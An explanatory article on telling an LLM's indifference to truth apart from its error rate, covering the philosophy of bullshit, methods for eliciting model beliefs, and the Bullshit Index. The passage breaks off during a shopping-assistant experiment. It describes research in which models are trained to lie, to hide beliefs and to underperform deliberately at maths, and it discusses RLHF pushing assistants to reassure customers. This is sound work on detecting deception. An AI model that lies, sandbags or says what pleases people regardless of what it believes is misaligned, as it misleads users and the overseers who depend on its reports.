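# Measuring indifference to truth in language models separately from their error rates

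## What indifference to truth is, and why error rates do not show it

Truth indifference is the degree to which a large language model's assertions do not depend on what the model takes to be true. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. The opposite of truth indifference is truth sensitivity. A truth-sensitive model's assertions change when, and only when, the facts or evidence available to it change.

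The usual measure of a chatbot's falsehoods is its error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong. An error rate helps people decide whether to rely on the answers, but it is a poor guide to why the wrong ones occur. A model may answer wrongly because it learned something false from its training text. It may also encode the right answer but assert a different one, or produce its answer by a process that the truth does not influence. Fixing the model requires knowing which of these happened, because better training text would correct a false belief but do little to reduce indifference to truth.

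A model's "belief" here is the answer it gives or encodes consistently when nothing pushes it towards another. Calling it a belief does not imply that the model is conscious. A "claim" is whatever the model asserts in the situation a researcher is testing.

### The liar, the bullshitter and the honest mistake

The idea of indifference to truth comes from moral philosophy. Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, develops it from a story about Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. She had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she had no idea what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts that it happened quite that way but accepts the story for the sake of argument. On his reading, Wittgenstein thought Pascal's fault was that "she is not even trying" to get it right. She was not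 lying, because she did feel bad and knew it, and she had not made a careless slip in an honest attempt to describe how she felt.

To tell a lie, a liar must think he knows the truth, and to tell a good one he must make the falsehood fit with the true things around it. On Frankfurt's account, the liar and the honest speaker therefore both respond to the facts as they understand them, though with opposite aims. The bullshitter chooses his statements to suit some other purpose, and whether they are true matters to him only where it might affect his chances of getting away with them.

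Bullshit can be true, and a count of false statements will miss it when it is. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy and is still wrong because of how it was made. Bullshit can also be carefully made. Some people in advertising and public relations use opinion polls and psychological tests to choose every word for its effect. Polish and effort in an answer are therefore not evidence of concern for the truth.

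Frankfurt also thinks that the bullshitter hides the fact that he never aimed to report the truth. This condition fits a politician better than it fits Pascal, who was probably only trying to speak colourfully. The mismatch looks minor in the essay, but it became important once philosophers applied the idea to machines.

A person who is sincerely wrong can say the same false thing as a liar or a bluffer. Suppose that a museum opens at ten, and three hotel clerks each tell a guest that it opens at nine. The mistaken clerk read an old leaflet and believes it. The lying clerk knows the right hour but wants the guest to leave the lobby. The bluffing clerk has no idea, and says nine because a prompt answer pleases guests and nine sounds right for a museum. Their answers differ only when their beliefs change. If the mistaken clerk sees the current opening hours, the answer becomes ten. If the lying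 clerk is convinced that the museum now opens at nine, the lie has to change too, perhaps to eight, because the clerk would now believe that nine is true. The bluffing clerk would still say nine after learning either thing.

### Fact, belief and claim

The clerks differ in how the fact, the belief and the claim relate. For a yes/no statement, each takes one of two values. The fact is whether the statement is true, the belief is whether the speaker believes it is true, and the claim is whether the speaker says it is true.

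Accuracy of beliefs, which is how often a system's beliefs match the facts, is easily confused with accuracy of claims, which is how often its claims match the facts. An ordinary error rate is one minus the accuracy of claims. Honesty compares a system's claims with its beliefs, regardless of the facts. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), written before chatbots were in wide use, distinguishes truthfulness from honesty in AI systems. It defines a truthful system as one that says only what is true, and an honest system as one that says only what it believes. A system that mistakes a plane for a bird and says "bird" is therefore honest but not truthful.

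Evans and colleagues recommended holding AI systems to truthfulness first, because an outside body can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also saw a loophole in honesty. If a falsehood brings a reward, an honest system has an incentive to believe it, and would then pass every honesty check while misinforming people. Truthfulness seems a sound standard for a regulator to enforce, but it does not help with diagnosis, since it treats the mistaken clerk, the lying clerk and the bluffing clerk alike. Evans and colleagues also use different vocabulary from the philosophers. They define a lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no effort to make it true, which covers much of what Frankfurt would call bullshit. The narrower and more common definition of a lie is a claim that contradicts the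 speaker's belief and that the speaker means others to take as true.

A language model is honest to the extent that its claims match its beliefs, and indifferent to truth to the extent that its claims would stay the same if its beliefs were different. A model's claims can often match its beliefs without depending on them at all.

### Three speakers with one error rate

Take 1,000 statements, of which 820 are true and 180 false, and ask three speakers to mark each one "true" or "false".

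Speaker A has correct beliefs about 82% of the statements and always says what A believes. A is therefore right 820 times and wrong 180 times.

Speaker B knows more, with correct beliefs about 900 of the statements. But B says the opposite of what B believes on one statement in ten, chosen at random regardless of whether the belief is correct. B states 810 of the 900 correct beliefs and reverses the other 90, which produces 90 errors. B also states 90 of the 100 incorrect beliefs, which produces 90 more errors, and reverses the other 10, which makes 10 claims true by accident. B therefore makes 810 + 10 = 820 correct claims, a proportion of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

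Speaker C says "true" every time, and is right 820 times because 820 of the statements are true.

| Speaker | Beliefs correct | Claims correct | Says "true" when believing the statement | Says "true" when disbelieving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 82% | 90% | 10% |
| C | any figure | 82% | 100% | 100% |

All three have an error rate of 18%, but they differ in the last two columns. Subtracting one column from the other gives a simple measure of how far the claim depends on the belief: 100 percentage points for A, 80 for B and 0 for C. B can be described as one-fifth indifferent, because it behaves like someone who consults their beliefs on 80% of the statements and tosses a fair coin on the other 20%. The coin contradicts the belief half the time, which gives the 10% of departures.

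C also shows why agreement between claims and beliefs is not enough to show honesty. Suppose C knows all 1,000 facts. C's claims then match its beliefs 820 times, so a researcher who only counted matches would call C 82% honest, even though C never used its knowledge. If the list contained only true statements, the same count would rate C 100% honest.

A liar could have the same error rate as the others in the group. Someone whose beliefs were right only 18% of the time, and who always said the opposite of what they believed, would also make 820 correct claims. This speaker's dependence is minus 100 points, as strong as A's but in the other direction. Such liars are unlikely in practice, but the example shows that lying and indifference are far apart on the scale even when the error rates are identical.

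If all three speakers were taught every fact on the list, A's accuracy would rise to 100% and B's to 90%, while C's would stay at 82%. A developer who saw only the original 18% error rate could not have predicted this. If the speakers were instead tested on a new list with equal numbers of true and false statements, C's accuracy would drop to 50%, while A's and B's would stay at 82% as long as each is equally good at recognising truths and falsehoods. A balanced list therefore exposes a speaker who always says "true", but it doesn't distinguish A from B, who differ only in how what they say relates to what they believe.

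The arithmetic was easy because the example stated the beliefs. For a language model, researchers have to find the beliefs, and what there is to find depends on how language models work.

### How a language model comes to make a claim

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

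p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and T is a setting known as the temperature. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and starts again. At a temperature close to zero it almost always takes the likeliest token, and at higher temperatures it takes more chances. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 will, if it samples from those figures, answer "no" one time in ten for no reason connected with the question. That is B's habit in miniature.

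The probabilities give researchers more information than the single answer a user sees. If a model assigns 0.72 to "yes", 0.18 to "no" and the rest to other tokens, then "yes" has 0.72 / 0.90, or 80%, of the two answers' combined probability. Some researchers treat such a figure as the model's degree of belief. Strictly, it is a probability about what text comes next, and calling it a belief requires further argument.

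Training sets the scores. In the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token across a vast collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each attempt. The objective does not include truth. Truth affects the scores only indirectly, because people write "the capital of France is Paris" far more often than "the capital of France is Berlin".

Developers then usually add reward-based training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. Often they train a second model to predict the ratings and use it in place of the raters. This method rewards what raters like, which includes true answers when the raters can recognise them. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades tasks with a checkable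 result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Correct answers earn the reward, but only on questions that a program can mark. Either method could change a model's claims without changing its beliefs, or change both, and we can't tell which from the number of correct answers.

Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs with a probe. As a model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces many numbers, called activations. A researcher records the activations for statements already known to be true or false, then trains a small classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier is often just a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off. If it also works on statements it was not trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, at least for statements of that kind. This does not show that the model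 uses that information when it answers.

### Whether a program can be indifferent at all

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that the way chatbots work makes them indifferent to truth. They also argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word for chatbots' errors, because it suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, a chatbot never tries to perceive the world, so it is bullshitting even when it gets things right.

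Their argument depends on the question Frankfurt's essay leaves open. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and divide it into two kinds. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, as when a student who has not done the reading tries to sound as if he had. Soft bullshit, such as Pascal's remark about the dog, lacks that intention.

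In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they must reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce text that passes for human, so its aim is to be convincing. They conclude that it is indifferent to truth in both cases. They anticipate the objection that a rock does not care about truth either, and reply that a rock does not produce sentences that look like assertions. Their case for hard bullshit is more tentative. They suggest that a chatbot's function is to pass for a normal partner in conversation, and that a function can play the part of an intention. Treating a system as if it had aims can help predict its behaviour, whether or not it literally has them. They accept that this step relies on contested views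 about mind and meaning.

The argument for soft bullshit is tidy, and I think it proves too much — 

it returns the same verdict on every program that lacks intentions, including one that looked up each answer in a reliable reference work before giving it. The half that allows for intentions argues from what the designers were after. But a program trained to imitate human text may come to encode which statements are true, because that helps in predicting what informed people write, and its answers may then depend on what it encodes. Hicks, Humphries and Slater grant that likely text will be true more often than chance, and reply that good human bullshit also contains some truth. That is correct, and it leaves speakers A and C indistinguishable. Telling them apart takes an experiment.

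Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts the comparison with human bullshitters but doubts that it applies so directly. Indifference might require an actual attitude, not just the lack of one. Even if the lack is enough, a speaker has to say something before anyone can accuse them of not caring whether it is true, and saying something normally takes an intention. Wind in the trees, for example, may make the sound "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

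Fisher avoids the difficulty by defining "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning mental states. It is producing content that can be true or false, in response to a fact-seeking prompt, without having assessed whether that content is true or false. The restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes fiction. A model that only predicts the next word is bullshitting under this definition, but one that checks a draft against reference texts before showing it, or passes a calculation to a program built for calculating, is not. This holds even if the answer is false or the sources are poor, so a model that faithfully repeats the errors of a bad encyclopaedia is in speaker A's position. Whether a model bullshits therefore depends on how its makers built it.

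One of Fisher's examples shows how hard it is to judge from answers alone whether a model is indifferent to truth. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. The reply described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a good-natured smile. A month later, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of any such incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its output, though Fisher left the cause open. A developer could also have trained the model to deny embarrassing stories about politicians, in which case it would deny true stories as well as invented ones. Asking about a mishap that did happen would test for this, because a model that denies both stories is no more sensitive to the truth than one that confirms both.

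Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lay behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a chatbot makes no claims in the full sense, so it has nothing to be honest or indifferent about. But they also hold that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs. It is hard to see how that could happen regularly unless the outputs, as readers ordinarily interpret them, varied with the facts. We can still measure how closely they vary, and by what route, even if "claim" is only a convenient word for them.

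Dependence does not require a mind either. A clock that runs ten minutes slow is never correct, but its reading depends entirely on the time, whereas a stopped clock is correct twice a day even though its reading does not depend on the time at all. We can tell the two apart without deciding what clocks intend. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly describes bullshit by its function, so that the term covers any process rewarded for seeming convincing, whether or not its output is accurate. The paper calls this "bullshit without bullshitter".

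*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the functional view measurable. It responds to critics who hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and who therefore define machine bullshit by what the designers intended. The paper replaces belief and intent with "effective belief", how the model internally represents reality, and "effective intent", which outcomes it prioritises. Its Bullshit Index measures how weakly a model's claims correlate with its effective beliefs. A model that sticks to a false belief scores low, while one that disregards its beliefs scores high, even if both make the same number of errors. Critics may still refuse to call the internal quantity a belief, but this objection matters less if the quantity stays stable when a question is reworded and predicts what the model says when nothing rewards a different answer. If it does neither, the index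 is only a correlation between two outputs of a program, and researchers can infer little from it about indifference to truth.

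## How to establish what a model believes

To find out whether a model's claims depend on its beliefs, a researcher needs an estimate of those beliefs that does not come from an answer key. Speaker A, for example, always says what A believes. If the researcher used the facts as a stand-in for A's beliefs, each of A's 180 honest mistakes would look like a contradiction between claim and belief. The honesty score would then measure only the accuracy of A's claims, and A would get 82% despite being perfectly honest.

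### Reading the probability of an answer

The method that needs the least compute is to give the model a question with lettered options and read the probability it assigns to each letter. These are next-token probabilities, so habits unrelated to belief can affect them. For example, a chat model that often opens with "Certainly" gives probability to that word regardless of what it encodes about the question.

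Training affects the figure too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. It measured calibration on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. To calculate the calibration gap, the researchers sorted the options into ten bands by confidence, then averaged the differences between each band's average confidence and the share of its options that were correct, giving more weight to bands with more options. Across the six models, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% after training, while the calibration gap grew from 6 percentage points to 22.

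Calibration compares confidence with the facts, and a model can be overconfident even when it reports its confidence accurately, so worse calibration after training does not show that the probabilities became a worse guide to belief. Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on belief. The researchers showed each model a question with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by 16 points on average when the researchers read it from the probability of "true" and by 27 points when the model chose from verbal labels such as "somewhat high". The researchers had inserted every option in turn, including the wrong ones, so the extra confidence cannot be justified by the model having worked out the answer.

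Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage doesn't establish what it believes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities on the same questions. Earlier studies disagree about which of the two is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

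### Asking more than once

Repeated sampling extends the idea to free-text answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question many times and used a second model to group the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. For base models, which have only learned to predict text, this confidence was well calibrated when the answers were a word or a sentence long.

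Their explanation is that training should remove miscalibration because correcting it improves the model's predictions. For example, if a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, it would predict better by moving some of that probability to other answers. This works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. Step-by-step reasoning broke the calibration, as the theory predicts, because the conclusion is hard to foresee before the reasoning exists. Reinforcement learning also broke the calibration.

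Giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove that a model believes it, because training can make a model repeat a falsehood it doesn't believe as consistently as it states its beliefs. Varying the question helps. MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty under pressure, treats the answers a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took this further. They put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. From the responses alone, without the correct answer, they inferred one number z between 0 and 1 for each case. They assumed that the chance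 of a "yes" decision rises with z:

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). For each prompt, α and β together set how high z must be before "yes" becomes the likelier response, and β sets how sharply the response switches. If a model's responses to different prompts had nothing in common, no value of z could predict them. For the most capable models, z inferred from some responses put the others in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%.

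In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power. This is good evidence that asking a model what it believes can work, at least for capable models with no evident reason to misreport. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary. Those models also often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take an equivalent decision described in terms of costs, so a model that refuses a bet may still believe the claim.

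A model can also hold different beliefs in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the replies came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. A researcher who elicits a belief in one conversation and a claim in another may therefore find a mismatch only because the model reached a different view in each.

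A model's decisions can reveal information that its stated beliefs leave out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Among patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of disease, those it chooses to treat may turn out to be ill more often than the rest. If so, its decisions contain information that the stated probability does not. The models' decisions did contain such information, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. This check uses the true diagnoses only to test whether the probability stated by the model is complete.

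Even well-worded questions may not reveal what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that if a model is keeping up a lie, further questions in the same conversation may only elicit more lying. The researcher must then infer the belief from how the model behaves in other contexts, and assume that the belief has not changed.

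### Four tests for a belief inside the model

A probe can get around insincere answers because it scores a statement from the model's activations rather than its replies. But researchers usually label the probe's training statements as true or false, so its score may reflect their knowledge as well as the model's.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief.

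Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong could hardly do that. Coherence requires the beliefs to be consistent with one another. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and it should believe "the cup is to the right of the dog" as strongly as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on compound sentences.

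Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output, which researchers can test by altering the activations. If they push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use.

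A probe that passes one test may fail another. Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. It scored over 80% on common facts, but when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. Coherence alone is also not enough to show that a probe tracks what a model believes, because "most Westerners believe this" can follow much the same logical pattern as "this is true".

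### Whether the accuracy test brings the facts back in

The accuracy criterion looks like a problem for anyone measuring indifference to truth separately from error. If an estimate of belief is good only when it agrees with the facts, the measurement again depends on which answers are correct.

How much harm an accuracy test does depends on which questions the researcher applies it to. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy only on settled questions that the model should be able to answer. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining and not with monetary policy. A researcher can fit a probe on the settled questions and then apply it unchanged to others, where it can show that the model believes something false. The harm comes from adjusting the probe until it is right on the same questions that will later test the model's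 honesty, because every honest mistake would then look like a lie.

Even when the two sets of questions are kept apart, a probe may have learned something other than truth. On settled questions, being true goes together with being easy to verify online and being accepted by scientists. If the probe learned one of those properties instead, nobody would notice until it was tested on a question where that property and truth differ. Coherence checks help because they need no answer key. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model should not be confident in both answers.

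Uniformity would give a reason to trust the probe on unfamiliar questions, but Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it. The activations that separate true from false statements can differ even between plain and negated sentences about cities. It therefore seems acceptable to require that a probe first pass the accuracy test on separate questions. Passing does not show that the probe still follows the model's belief when that belief is false, and testing that requires a model with a known false belief.

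### Giving a model a known belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a model believe falsehoods in three ways. They told the model a falsehood in its instructions, edited the parts of its network associated with a fact, or trained it further on tens of thousands of invented articles and other documents that treated the falsehood as true. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. One of the 24 falsehoods was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model did more than repeat the falsehood, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and they had another model argue against the falsehood.

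The effects of editing mostly did not spread beyond the edited fact. Instructions led the model to use the falsehood in related tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Training on documents worked best, and the model usually kept the resulting beliefs through argument and longer reasoning. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

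The probes gave conflicting results. Ordinary truth probes classed most of the falsehoods as true, whether they came from instructions or documents, even though the models had abandoned the ones from instructions when questioned. Slocum and colleagues then trained probes to pick out implanted falsehoods. These succeeded except on the most plausible falsehoods from the document training. Their success does not prove that the models disbelieved the falsehoods, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have relied on that difference.

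An instruction meant only to make a model lie can also change what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. In the role-play scenarios in MASK, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, scoring "I am Qwen" as a lie would count an honest answer as dishonest.

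### Why a trained falsehood may be a reflex

Many researchers create lying models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Smith and colleagues argue that standard fine-tuning shapes a model's actions, not its beliefs. The procedure makes responses like those in the examples more likely. If every example response is "the sky is green", the model could satisfy the training equally well by coming to believe it, by saying it while still believing that the sky is blue, or by learning to produce "green" whenever the question comes up, without drawing on any belief.

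Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of animals between deception by instinct, by learned habit and by intent. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without thinking about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent thinks. One way to tell habit from intent is to change what the audience knows. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who is plainly not fooled is probably acting on a learned habit. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is likely acting on a learned habit too.

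A reflexive answer matters for measuring indifference because the model would give the same answer if it believed something else. Scoring that answer as a lie would wrongly imply that it depends on what the model believes.

Observers often infer a person's beliefs from what the person wants and does. Smith and colleagues note that it is unclear what a language model wants, if anything, and that in a plain conversation its only actions are more words. Models that carry out tasks with software tools provide more evidence, but their behaviour also has more possible explanations.

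Slocum and colleagues showed that further training can make a model believe a falsehood, at least when the training text describes a world in which it is true. Smith and colleagues accept this, but reply that researchers still have to check whether the training worked, using the same imperfect methods they use for any other belief.

### Testing lie detectors on verified beliefs

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set out in *Did you lie?* to build lying models whose beliefs they could check. They sort the evidence for a belief into three kinds: behavioural evidence, from what a model says or does, including its written reasoning; internal evidence, from its activations; and instillation evidence, from how someone put the belief there. They do not claim that any of these is enough by itself. They also acknowledge that the task is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it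 says already means detecting a lie, so researchers can only build test cases that some method can catch.

The earlier test cases were weaker than they had seemed. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about its own behaviour are also unreliable. Even without such training, it said it had four hidden behaviours in response to 17.5 to 20% of relevant questions, compared with 0 to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

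Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some had a hidden belief about the user's sex, some deliberately did badly at mathematics in English, and others had habits such as inventing citations. Each model mentioned its secret in the reasoning it wrote before answering, then denied it in the answer. They discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

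Since they had trained the models on written reasoning too, the models might only have been imitating it. So they tested two of the groups on unfamiliar tasks that drew on the belief indirectly. One was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's sex. The models based on Qwen 3.5 behaved as though the user had the sex they were trained to attribute to them in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. Even a firm belief would not produce 100%, because many tasks allowed a suitable answer without it.

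Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors. The first was another language model that judged the full transcript, including the reasoning. The "Apollo" probe reads the model's activations during its answer, and the "Did-You-Lie" probe reads them as the model replies when asked whether it lied. The fourth detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. For comparison, they also ran the detectors on 31 models simply instructed to lie about trivia.

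Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. AUROC is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures, and perfect detection gives 1. The balanced accuracy figures in the table are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
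|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. The Apollo probe seems to have failed partly because of its threshold, which was set to flag 1% of ordinary responses. The probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times in four, but the threshold no longer separated the two.

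To test instructed lies, Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took those correct answers as evidence of belief. Nearly every lie in such a test is false and nearly every honest answer is true, so a judge could score well by checking answers against the facts, without detecting any belief.

Cooney and colleagues also gave a model the secret about the user's sex through instructions instead of training. The Did-You-Lie probe then scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had caused its drop, while the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions stayed near chance. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The low scores may somewhat understate how well the detectors work, because some of the trained "lies" could still be reflexes.

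### When training distorts the estimate

Estimating a model's beliefs from its own answers is least reliable when researchers want to know how training changed the model. For example, a model might encode a product as probably unsafe before developers train it on ratings from customers who like reassurance. It could then learn to call the product safe, both in sales conversations and in reply to a neutral question. A researcher who treats the neutral reply as the model's belief will find that it matches what the model tells customers. Training will seem to have changed the model's belief, when it may have changed only its answers.

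Measuring a model's beliefs by asking for probabilities can also overstate its indifference to truth. Suppose training makes a model express near-certainty about everything when asked for a probability, but leaves its ordinary claims unchanged. Its stated beliefs would hardly vary between statements, so its claims would appear unrelated to them. The researcher would report a rise in truth indifference when only the way the model reports confidence had changed.

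Ordinary training probably causes such distortions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. RLHF can also lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

Researchers could avoid the distortion from training by using the model's beliefs from before training, but anything the model had learned since would then count as a departure from its beliefs. A better check is to compare estimates that training is unlikely to distort in the same way, such as stated probabilities, decisions in separate conversations and the output of a probe trained on the model's activations. If only the stated probabilities change, training has probably changed how the model reports its beliefs. If all the estimates change together, a real change of belief is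 more likely. Researchers may have to refit the probe before comparing them, because training can also change how the activations encode truth.

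## Measuring how closely claims follow beliefs

Once researchers have estimated what a model believes about a set of statements, they can collect its claims about the same statements and calculate how strongly the two are related. Liang and colleagues express this relationship as a single number, the Bullshit Index. The index is simple to compute, but it depends on which statements are chosen and how readily the model says "true". Both factors matter a good deal in the experiment that made the index known.

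### The Bullshit Index

The formula is

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p, the model's belief, and y, its claim. For each statement, p is the probability between 0 and 1 that the model gives to the statement being true. The claim y is 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. Because y has only two values, r takes a form known as the point-biserial correlation:

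r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model calls true, and μ₀ is the average belief in those it calls false. The standard deviation σ measures how widely the beliefs are spread, and q is the share of statements the model calls true. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and the vertical bars in the index remove its sign.

Suppose a speaker's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the speaker calls the first two true and the last two false. Then μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and q is 0.5. The correlation is 0.70 / 0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99, and the index is 0.01. Other speakers with the same beliefs get these results:

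| Claims | r | Bullshit Index | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Says what it believes |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | Says the opposite of what it believes |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Makes claims nearly unrelated to its beliefs |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | undefined | undefined | Calls everything true |

A consistent liar scores as low as an honest speaker, as it should under Frankfurt's account. Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to tell the two apart.

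The formula does not depend on which statements are true. If all four beliefs were mistaken, the speaker in the top row would be wrong every time and still score 0.01.

The index doesn't exist for the bottom row, because a speaker who calls everything true has no statements from which to calculate μ₀. The index therefore can't be used for speaker C from the earlier example, who ignores its beliefs completely. If such a speaker called one statement in a thousand false, the index would exist, but μ₀ would come from that one statement alone.

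A sincere speaker does not always score near zero either. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the speaker calls a statement true whenever its belief is above 0.5, then μ₁ is 0.75, μ₀ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.289. The correlation is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. The correlation is below 1 because the speaker makes the same claim whether its belief is 0.51 or 0.99.

The index gets worse if the speaker's cut-off moves. If the same speaker calls a statement true whenever its belief is above 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, even though each claim still follows from the belief by a fixed rule with no randomness. A very cautious speaker with a cut-off of 0.9 would also score 0.48.

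The index also depends on the list of statements. Speaker B says that 90% of the statements it believes are true, and says the same of 10% of those it disbelieves. If B is certain of every belief and believes half the list, its index is 0.20. If B believes 95% of the list, its index is 0.50, even though it answers at the same rates. Comparing indices from different tests is therefore risky. Comparing one model before and after training on the same statements is safer, but a change in the cut-off can still produce a difference.

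BullshitBench, whose results Arena publishes, has a similar name but measures whether models object to nonsensical questions.

### A shopping assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues used the index to study what RLHF does to a model's claims. Their main experiment used 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios. In each, a customer chooses among three products and can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of each product's features. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen on a television.

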